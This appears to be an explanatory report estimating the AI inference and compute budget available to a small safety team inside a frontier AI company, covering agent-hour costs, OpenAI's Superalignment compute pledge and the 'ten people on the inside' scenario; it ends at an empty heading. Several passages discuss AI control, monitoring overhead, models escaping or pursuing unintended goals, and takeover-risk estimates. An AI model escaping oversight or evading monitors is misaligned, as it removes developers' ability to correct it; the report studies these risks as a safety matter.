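# How much AI inference a small safety team inside an AI company can get

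## What an agent-hour is and what determines its cost

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. They also employ researchers who study how those models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems or escaping human control. These researchers now use the models for much of their daily work, including writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. A safety team's output therefore depends on how much *inference*, or running of trained models to produce output, the company lets it use. No company publishes its safety team's inference budget, so any figure is an estimate based on other data, including the team's size and the cost of an hour of an AI agent's work.

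### The team

This report considers a safety team of ten to thirty people in a company of thousands. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. A team of thirty would be 0.7% of the March workforce and 0.4% of the planned one.

Safety staff as a whole are more numerous, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The best public count is in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column of 18 March. The labs declined to give Olson numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000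 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts, as well as people who protect users' mental health, which is a different kind of safety work. It probably also missed staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one.

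A narrower definition of safety staff gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 full-time technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, about the team size considered here. The gap between 15 people and a share of 373 is probably due more to who counts as safety staff than to hiring.

A later attempt to get numbers from the companies mostly failed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) asked developers how many technical staff each of their safety teams had. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave sizes. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+" for a centre that works on product safety. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

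Team boundaries are also hard to define. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. People doing the same work may therefore draw on one allocation of inference or on several. Membership also changes quickly. OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers around the start of October, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Losing three people would shrink a team of ten by nearly a third. Two years earlier, a former researcher said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on artificial general intelligence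 safety had left.

### From tokens to agent-hours

Models read and write text in *tokens*. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*. Customers pay separately for the tokens the model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). The *API price* is what an outside customer pays per token when its software calls the model directly.

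An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools. At each step, a program sends the model its task and a transcript of everything so far. The model writes some text, often ending in a command, and the program runs the command and adds the result to the transcript. A run of 30 steps is therefore charged for the same growing transcript again and again, as *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, notes about agent bills. *Caching* reduces this cost because the provider stores the part of the transcript that the model has already processed and charges a fraction of the normal input price when the agent needs it again.

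An *agent-hour* is one agent running for one hour of clock time, including time it spends waiting for an experiment to finish. OpenAI reports its internal use in *agent-workdays*, each of which is eight agent-hours.

A company could set a team's budget in tokens, dollars, accelerators or agent-hours. Servers meter tokens, and engineers usually set *rate limits* (caps on tokens per minute, simultaneous agents or spending per period) in tokens or something close to them. But a million tokens can cost very different amounts, because on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a token of output costs a hundred times as much as a token of cached input. A budget in dollars accounts for these differences, but the same sum buys more work after every price cut. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, are the physical resource a company has to divide. Converting chips into tokens, though, requires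 knowing the model's size and how efficiently the company serves it, and companies don't disclose either. Agent-hours come closest to measuring the work a team gets done, although one agent-hour can use fifty times as many tokens as another.

### A worked hour

The cost of an agent-hour is a sum of three products:

cost per agent-hour = (fresh input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

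An illustrative agent might, in one hour, read 300,000 tokens of fresh input and 5 million tokens of cached input and write 60,000 tokens of output. In early October 2026, Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5 were $4 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 per million of cached input and $20 per million of output. At those prices, the fresh input costs $1.20, the cached input $1.00 and the output $1.20, for a total of $3.40. Cached input makes up 93% of the tokens and 29% of the cost.

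Anthropic charges 25% more for input that it stores in the cache for five minutes. An agent of this kind would store nearly all of its new input, which raises the cost of the hour to $3.70. Opus 5.5 also has an unusually low price for input read from the cache, at 5% of the normal input price. The rate for most Claude models is 10%, at which the hour would cost $4.40.

The cost also depends on the model. The same tokens cost $1.10 on Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest current model on the list, and $7.25 on Claude Fable 5.1.

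The ratio of cached to fresh input follows from the loop. Suppose the agent takes *n* steps in the hour, each step adds the same amount of fresh input, and every later step rereads all of it from the cache. If *F* is the total of fresh input, the first step rereads nothing, the second rereads *F*/*n*, the third twice that, and so on, which adds up to

cached input = *F* × (*n* − 1) / 2

With 300,000 fresh tokens and 5 million cached ones, *n* is about 34, or roughly one step every hundred seconds. The formula also shows why doubling an agent's speed more than doubles its hourly cost. An agent that takes 68 steps of the same size in an hour reads and writes twice as much new text but rereads four times as much old text, so its hour costs about $8.80.

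The table applies Opus 5.5 list prices to some variations on the same hour. All the token counts are invented for illustration.

| Variation | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 300,000 | 5 million | 60,000 | $3.40 |
| No caching | 5.3 million | none | 60,000 | $22.40 |
| Longer context | 300,000 | 15 million | 60,000 | $5.40 |
| Longer context, higher effort | 300,000 | 15 million | 120,000 | $6.60 |
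| The same, with four subagents | 1.5 million | 75 million | 600,000 | $33.00 |
| 15 minutes of work, 45 of waiting | 75,000 | 1.25 million | 15,000 | $0.85 |

In the longer-context case, the agent starts the hour with about 300,000 tokens of code and logs already in its transcript. Anthropic adds no surcharge for long transcripts on its recent models, which accept up to a million tokens, so the extra cost comes entirely from rereading the transcript.

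A higher effort setting lets the model reason for longer before it acts. Providers bill that reasoning as output tokens, the most expensive kind, and the cost-tracking vendor Finout lists the setting among the factors that determine what a finished task costs. An agent that reasons for longer may finish sooner, so the task can cost less even if each hour costs more.

An agent can start subagents to work on parts of its task in parallel. If it runs four for an hour, all working as hard as it does, the session costs $33, almost ten times the base case. Strictly, that is five agent-hours at $6.60 each, but a company that counts sessions would record it as one. A budget of $1,000 a day buys about 294 agent-hours in the base case, but only 30 of these hour-long sessions.

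An agent costs less to run when it spends part of the hour waiting. One that spends fifteen minutes setting up a training job and the rest of the hour waiting for it uses perhaps a quarter of the tokens of one that works the whole hour. Anthropic's hosted agent service adds $0.08 per hour of runtime but doesn't charge for idle time. However, the cheapest form of cache lasts only five minutes, so when the training job ends, an agent with a 150,000-token transcript has to cache all of it again. This costs about $0.75, compared with $0.03 to read it from a live cache, and nearly doubles the cost of the hour.

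Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait for batch processing, which suits a job like grading thousands of stored transcripts but not an agent that needs each answer before its next step. Its fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's worked example of a one-hour coding session on the older Claude Opus 5, with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output, costs $0.71, or $0.53 with caching. The base case above has about a hundred times as much input. Data is needed to tell which of the two is closer to safety research, and Anthropic's automated alignment experiments provide a measured cost to compare with these hypothetical ones.

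### Price, serving cost and lost revenue

Companies often value their internal AI use at the API price, so if a team is said to have "spent" $3.40 on an agent-hour, that is what a customer would have paid. The company itself pays the *serving cost*, which covers the chips, the electricity and the data centre. This cost grows with use. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing who formerly led compute research at a RAND centre, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that using AI ten times more heavily costs the provider roughly ten times more money.

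Companies don't publish what it costs them to serve a token, so how far that cost lies below the API price can only be inferred. One hint is that Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 tokens at a half-price batch rate to customers who don't need an immediate answer, and it seems unlikely that the company loses money on each token. If serving costs a third of the list price, which is only an assumption, the agent-hour priced at $3.40 would cost the company about $1.13.

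The third number is the revenue the company gives up when it runs a researcher's agent on chips that could have served a customer. It depends more on the time of day than on the agent because, as Heim notes, demand spikes when users are awake. In a quiet period, running the agent on idle chips costs little more than the electricity, since the company has already paid for the hardware. At a busy time, the same agent-hour may displace a paying customer and cost the company the full $3.40, or more if the customer leaves for a competitor. A company short of capacity therefore has a reason to ration its own staff's usage.

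If a safety lead asks for $10,000 of inference a day at API prices, the request might cost the company a few thousand dollars in actual expenses, or the full $10,000 in lost revenue if the usage displaces sales to customers. The finance and research departments could argue about the request in good faith while using different figures for its cost.

### The compute that experiments use

The formula covers only the inference that runs the agents, not the experiments they launch. A safety researcher's agent may train a small model to behave deceptively and then test whether a detector catches it, or record a model's internal activity across many prompts. These jobs need their own accelerator time, which the agent's token count doesn't include. A training job that occupies eight accelerators for an hour, at an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, costs $24, about seven times as much as the agent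 that started it.

Some experiments consist of inference, so their cost is easy to confuse with the cost of agent labour. Suppose an agent writes a test of 10,000 prompts and runs it on Opus 5.5, which answers each with 2,000 tokens. The 20 million output tokens cost $200 even at the batch price, as much as 59 agent-hours in the base case. Both would appear as tokens on an internal bill, but only the agent-hours would count as agent labour.

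Heim finds it useful to divide a company's compute into *R&D compute*, which is used for research and training, and compute used to serve customers. He cites recent reports that put the R&D part at roughly 60%. The compute a safety team's agents use counts as R&D even though it is used for inference, so the team competes for capacity with the company's other researchers as well as with its customers. If the company divided its R&D compute equally among researchers, each team would get its *headcount share*. This is a natural starting point for an estimate, although a company may divide its compute differently.

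A team can have plenty of agent inference but very little experiment compute. Its agents write code in minutes and wait days for accelerators, so the team accumulates many cheap agent-hours with few results. The opposite also happens when a team has a reserved block of accelerators but a tight rate limit on agents. People then write the code by hand, and the accelerators sit idle between experiments. More agent-hours would greatly help the second team but hardly help the first.

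## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team

The best-documented case of a safety team running short of compute is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in May 2024. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team worked on. People familiar with the team's work say it never got anything close to that, while OpenAI says the promise covered safety work across the company. The team asked for GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator), not time with AI agents, which few researchers used then. But agents run on the same chips, so the case is evidence of what happens when a safety team asks for a share of those chips.

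### The pledge

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team was to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of the company's earlier alignment team joined, according to a post by Leike that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

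The plan depended on compute because the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human and run it at large scale, so that AI would do most of the work of aligning later systems. Before trusting such a researcher, the team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check that the team's methods caught them.

The announcement states the pledge twice, in different words. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which a reader would probably take to mean that the compute was for the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the same 20% "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". There, it calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but says it expects many other teams to contribute, so this wording allows for some of the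 compute to go to others.

OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. So both versions of the pledge were for aligning superintelligence, not for safety work in general.

Few people outside the company read the promise so closely. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute it had "secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future capacity. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

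### Refused requests and the end of the team

The main account of what the team received is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, by Fortune's AI editor. It draws on half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI reassesses its compute budgets every quarter and that the team's budget was always far below the promised share. Between budget rounds, OpenAI's researchers can request extra GPUs for new projects, which the company calls "flex" compute, but its leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests.

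Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, according to these sources. Others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

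Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever's. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research. The company told the remaining members that it was reassigning them.

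Neither Leike nor Kahn gives a figure for the compute the team received, so all that is known is that it was well below 20%. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. They were also close to a team with a grievance, and may not have known how much compute other safety work was getting. Still, they all agreed about the shortfall, and Leike, the team's former head, had publicly complained that compute was short.

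The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. These sources described Sutskever as the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, which would mean that the allocation depended heavily on his standing in the company. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, even a cofounder in good standing couldn't get the team what OpenAI had promised.

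### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. If so, they wanted OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking. They asked for the percentage of compute it gave to safety research only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He added that the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts throughout the company, not for one team. Altman posted much the same on 1 August, and Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduced his message. He wrote "at least 20%", but the article paraphrased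 this as "up to 20%".

The pledge became broader each time OpenAI restated it:

| Statement | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023, opening | 20% of compute secured to date | None given | "This effort", just after introducing the team |
| Announcement, July 2023, later paragraph | 20% of compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams |
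| Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | Multiple years | Safety across the company |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | None given | Safety across the company |

OpenAI's account of who was to receive the compute is reasonable, since OpenAI announced that many teams would contribute. Its account of what the compute was for is harder to reconcile with the announcement. In 2023, OpenAI described the safety of current models as separate work, but by 2024 that work could count towards the 20%.

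What counts as safety work could make a very large difference to the percentage a company reports. The 2023 announcement describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, as an alignment technique, but OpenAI also uses it to make its products useful. A company that counted all such training as safety could report a high percentage while its safety researchers waited for GPUs. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but it doesn't appear to have published a breakdown that would rule it out.

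### What 20% could amount to

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It might even have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

Part of the confusion is that "compute" can mean a number of chips or the amount of work they do. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 accelerators in July 2023. If it set aside 20% of them for four years, safety research would get 2,000 accelerators, or about 70 million accelerator-hours. But if the 20% was a fifth of what all the chips could do in one year, spread over four, safety research would get 17.5 million accelerator-hours, equivalent to 500 accelerators, or 5% of the original stock, for four years. At the $3 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, the first allocation is worth $210 million and the second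 $53 million.

"Secured" is vague too. It could mean only the chips that OpenAI was already using, or it could also include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received, which would make 20% a larger amount of compute.

The words "to date" matter most over time, because they tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a promise worth *p*% of the 2023 stock shrinks as a share of the total:

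share after *t* years = *p* / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If OpenAI's total compute triples every year, a promise of 5% of the 2023 stock equals about 1.7% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after two. The table applies the same growth rate to the other readings of the promise. Each column shows the share of OpenAI's total compute at that date.

| Reading of the pledge | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
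|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Tripling each year is close to what OpenAI has reported. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts of power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that the first two are year-end figures. Five per cent of 0.2 gigawatts is 10 megawatts, or about 0.5% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. The true share would be somewhat lower if OpenAI had less capacity in July 2023 than at the end of that year.

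Growth in electrical power also understates growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the 5% would fall to about 1.3% after one year and 0.3% after two.

Under the 5% reading, all of OpenAI's work on superintelligence alignment would have received about 0.2% of the company's compute by July 2026. A team of 25 would have been about 0.6% of OpenAI's workforce in March 2026, so an equal split of compute among all employees would have given the team almost three times as much. Only the first reading in the table gives a share that stays well above the 3%, 1% and 0.3% estimated for a small team in the later "ten people on the inside" scenario.

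Even a share that looks negligible could supply a lot of agent labour, however, because a team's share can shrink while its amount of compute stays the same. The 500 accelerators in the example would still be available in 2026, and they could do things that were impossible in 2023. At $3 an hour each, they cost $1,500 an hour to run. If an agent-hour costs the company $1.13 to serve, as assumed earlier, the same money would pay for about 1,300 agents running around the clock, or about 50 for each member of a team of 25.

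The fixed base limits experiments on the largest models more than it limits the use of agents, because experiments tend to need more compute as the models they study grow. A team with enough chips to retrain the company's best model in 2023 might not be able to retrain its 2026 successor with the same chips.

### Why the team had to keep asking

The pledge gave the Superalignment team very little to rely on when it asked for GPUs. The growth of OpenAI's compute can't explain why the team's requests were refused, because the refusals came within the first ten months.

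The pledge had no schedule. Strictly, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet it, so an executive who refused a request in early 2024 could say that more than three years were left. The pledge also didn't clearly name a recipient, so compute that went to other teams could count towards it. And OpenAI doesn't seem to have reserved particular chips. Giving the team more meant taking GPUs from another group, perhaps one with a training run under way or a product about to launch. The team had to win the argument for GPUs again with each request, much as it would have without a pledge.

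Public pressure might have helped, but only employees could see the quarterly budgets, and speaking about them was risky. Kahn reported that departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was removing it.

A stronger commitment might give a named team 500 accelerators from a set date and increase the number each quarter as the company's total grows. Other teams could borrow idle chips if they returned them on request. The safety team would then know within a day if the company broke its promise, instead of arguing about what a four-year average meant.

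A lack of demand doesn't explain the shortfall, because the team asked for more compute than it had and OpenAI routinely refused. It would still have been reasonable for OpenAI to start with a small allocation and build up. A new team of 25 probably couldn't have made good use of a fifth of the company's compute in its first year, and a large reservation that nobody else could borrow would have left chips idle.

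The refusals are weaker evidence about how much inference a safety team can get for agents, because a company can grant inference a few dollars at a time without taking a block of GPUs away from another team. It might refuse a safety team's request for a large training run and still let every member use agents freely. But the case does show that a publicly promised percentage is a poor guide to how much compute a particular team will get.

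### Later commitments

No frontier AI company appears to have pledged a fixed share of its compute to safety since then, as of early October 2026. A pledge could have been made without attracting much attention, and companies may have internal targets that they don't publish. They also have little outside incentive to report a figure. The Future of Life Institute grades them on 37 indicators, but none is specifically about the share of compute spent on safety. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

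AI companies have also given resources to outside researchers. In July 2025, Anthropic said it was "contributing compute resources" to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute’s Alignment Project*. The statement didn't include an amount. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million to the same fund. Neither contribution gives the companies' own safety teams any compute.

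OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The article mentions no minimum for safety compute. Altman said the same day that OpenAI was investing more in safety, security and the monitoring of agents, but the article gives no amount.

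In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This compute goes to operations rather than research. If the monitored work uses 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 20, or a sixth of the new total. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count all the monitoring compute as safety compute without giving its safety researchers any more GPUs.

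## The "ten people on the inside" scenario and its compute estimates

In January 2025, eight months after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Buck Shlegeris published *Ten people on the inside*. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, or how to limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developers. In the post, he imagines ten worried employees who get 3% of their company's compute, though the company has promised them nothing. Commenters argued for 1% and 0.3%, and gave their reasons. All three figures are guesses, but Anthropic's accounts now make it possible to convert them into dollars.

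### The scenario

Shlegeris describes several levels of caution that a company might bring to *misalignment*, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A very careful developer would aim for less than a 1% chance that its models escape in their first year of deployment. A reasonable developer in a hurry would take more risk. The ten people work at a less cautious developer that is rushed, bad at implementing safety measures, and unwilling to put much effort into them. Its leaders occasionally talk about the dangers of AI but don't take misalignment very seriously.

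The ten still have some freedom, because people at this kind of startup who take the initiative can mostly do what they like. But they have little political capital, and they are safe only as long as letting them work is easier than firing them. Whatever they build therefore has to be cheap. It also can't make another team's work harder, because the company will roll it back if it does. Systems for their own use can be as complicated as they like.

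Shlegeris thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk from their company. They could collect evidence that its models are dangerous, implement safeguards or do alignment research. People outside the company could help by developing techniques that work on a small budget. He considers the situation "scarily plausible" for a company with a clear lead. If many companies are deploying powerful AI at once, he thinks at least some of them will very likely be this careless.

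The 3% figure is a minor detail of the post. Shlegeris writes that he "sometimes" imagines the team with that much, and mentions it to show how small the budget is. The commenters who disputed the figure thought it was far too big.

### The arguments for 3%, 1% and 0.3%

The commenter who defends the 3% says that Shlegeris chose it "because I argued for increasing this number". The commenter is almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, whom the post credits with helping to develop its ideas. He starts from headcount. If the company has around 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of them and might expect 1% of the compute.

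He then argues that the team could get more than this, because much of what it wants to do is obviously reasonable and has more than one justification. His examples are monitoring how staff use the company's models, fine-tuning a model to give forecasts and advice, and using models for safety research. An executive who doesn't care about misalignment might still approve the monitoring to catch security problems, or the forecasting model to help with planning.

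The case for 0.3% comes from a commenter who is very probably Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, since others call him Rohin and he mentions his experience at Google. In an addition dated 7 February, he accepts 1% as the starting point and lowers it for two reasons. First, the team doesn't do compute-heavy capabilities work. Second, he argues that the team's work should be less useful to the company than what other researchers are doing, because otherwise they would already be doing it.

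Shah's estimate also depends on who the ten people are. He estimates 0.3% for ten safety researchers picked at random and says a well-selected group might get about 1%, though 3% still seems unlikely to him. One respondent concedes that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy" and calls this atypical among safety people. The Superalignment team's experience supports the need for political savvy, since most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute depended on Sutskever's influence.

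The three estimates share a formula:

team's share of compute = (team size / number of researchers) × *m*

Here *m* is the team's share of compute divided by the share it would get under an equal split. It is 3 under Greenblatt's argument, 1 under an equal split and 0.3 under Shah's argument. Separating *m* from the headcount is useful because the number of researchers at these companies has grown a lot since January 2025.

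Greenblatt's argument for a high *m* is weaker if the team has to use its own compute for company-wide monitoring. At the 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring, a team with 3% of the company's compute could monitor about 15% of the company's work and would have nothing left for research. Monitoring with lower overhead would cover more work, but a team could nominally receive a large share of compute and still have few agents for its own projects.

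Shah's argument that the team's work must be less useful assumes that the company is good at spotting useful work. A careless company might overlook something valuable, and Shah himself suggests combining monitoring with analyses that the company would want anyway. But the size of the allocation depends on how useful managers think the work is. Anthropic treats its chips as one pool and assigns capacity wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Under a rule like that, a team whose managers undervalue its work will get less than its headcount share.

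Shah doesn't think the number matters much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection is that almost anything useful the team does will disrupt other people's work. Even collecting information means bothering busy people. If he is right, colleagues may stop cooperating before the team runs out of compute.

Another commenter, probably Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, agrees with Shah about this and also objects to the 3%. He asks readers to multiply it by their own estimate of a lab's compute spending, and then asks whether a careless company would give that much money to people working on a topic it doesn't care about, at the expense of those working on topics it does.

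He also thinks that 3% is probably more than OpenAI promised the Superalignment team. OpenAI's compute grew so much that by January 2025, 5% of its 2023 stock was 1% of the total or less, and 20% of that stock was between 2.5% and 3.8% of the total. So he is right on most readings of the pledge that fix the amount in 2023. The Superalignment team was also more than twice as large as the team in the scenario.

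### Plan D

Greenblatt returned to a similar situation in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), which ranks possible responses by how much political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months.

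Plan D is for a company that gives safety almost no institutional support. According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, a small internal team puts limited compute towards reducing the risk and prepares for a plausibly safe *handoff*, the point at which people start relying on AI systems to do the safety work. Plan E covers the case where hardly anyone at the company is working on the problem. The abstract estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E, and recommends focusing mainly on Plans C and D.

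Inference matters more in Plan D than in the original scenario. A team that only builds monitors needs enough compute to run them, but a team preparing to hand research over to AI needs to run many agents and check their work, probably while the company's other researchers want to do the same.

Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt appears to have published a revised percentage since then. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says Greenblatt is also one of the people behind Plan A, a more recent proposal that it describes as a positive vision from the group that wrote the forecast AI 2027. Plan A is very different from the scenario of ten people with a small budget.

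### The percentages in dollars

Hatfield-Dodds's multiplication was hard in early 2025 because AI companies said little about their compute spending. Anthropic has since published much more, to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and amended it a week later.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent $2.38 billion of this serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. That is about two thirds of the total, slightly more than the 60% Heim cited for R&D. R&D compute would cost about $11.9 billion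 over a full year at the same rate.

Anthropic's compute spending rose sharply over the summer. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it totaled nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If two thirds of that again went to R&D, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on R&D compute.

This estimate may be too high. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, so customers may have used much of it. If they used all of it, and other serving costs stayed at their first-half level, Anthropic was spending only about $13 billion a year on R&D compute.

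The table divides each percentage among ten people. The early 2025 column uses the same estimate for the first half of that year, when Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on R&D compute.

| Share of R&D compute | Per person per year, early 2025 rate ($2.4 billion) | Early 2026 rate ($11.9 billion) | Third quarter of 2026, high estimate ($26 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0.7 million | $3.6 million | $7.8 million |
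| 1% | $2.4 million | $12 million | $26 million |
| 3% | $7.2 million | $36 million | $78 million |

For the whole team, 3% was worth about $72 million a year when Shlegeris wrote his post, $360 million in early 2026, and perhaps $780 million by the third quarter. These sums exclude the compute that serves customers, but Shlegeris imagined 3% of all the company's compute. For Anthropic, that would have been about $540 million a year in early 2026.

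Anthropic isn't the careless company in the scenario. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about twelve times the scenario's ten. Anthropic's accounts show how large the sums are at a frontier company, but they don't show what it gives its safety researchers.

### Whether a company would grant the money

A company is unlikely to give ten people 3% of its compute for work it doesn't value. At the early 2026 rate, they would use about $178 million of compute in six months, more than a quarter of the most Anthropic could have spent on free public access to Claude. At the third-quarter rate, each person would use $78 million of compute a year, roughly twelve times the $6.6 million in revenue per employee that Anthropic reported, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

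The lost revenue could be much larger than the cost. Anthropic says customers consistently want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers. If it could have sold the team's 3% on the same terms, it would have brought in about $2.4 billion a year. This is an upper limit, since extra customers might pay less and not every research chip is suitable for serving them. But a finance department would surely bring up the lost revenue.

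The 0.3% would cost $36 million a year at the early 2026 rate and could displace up to $240 million in sales. A careless company would probably still refuse if the team asked for it all at once. But the company might never face that decision, because much of a team's inference is ordinary agent sessions that nobody approves individually. A reserved block of chips for experiments would be much more visible.

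By the same figures, agents seem to cost less to run than the first section assumed. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on compute for paying customers, whereas the worked example put serving cost at a third of the API price. At 15%, the $3.40 agent-hour would cost about $0.50 to serve instead of $1.13. The comparison is rough, because subscribers don't pay by the token and large customers may get discounts.

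Even at $1.13 an hour, each person's $3.6 million share of the 0.3% would pay for about 360 agents running around the clock, far more than anyone could supervise. If five sixths of the money went on experiments, the rest would still pay for 60. A team that received anything like these sums would run short of time to read its agents' results before it ran short of agents.

### Why a share of compute is not a share of inference

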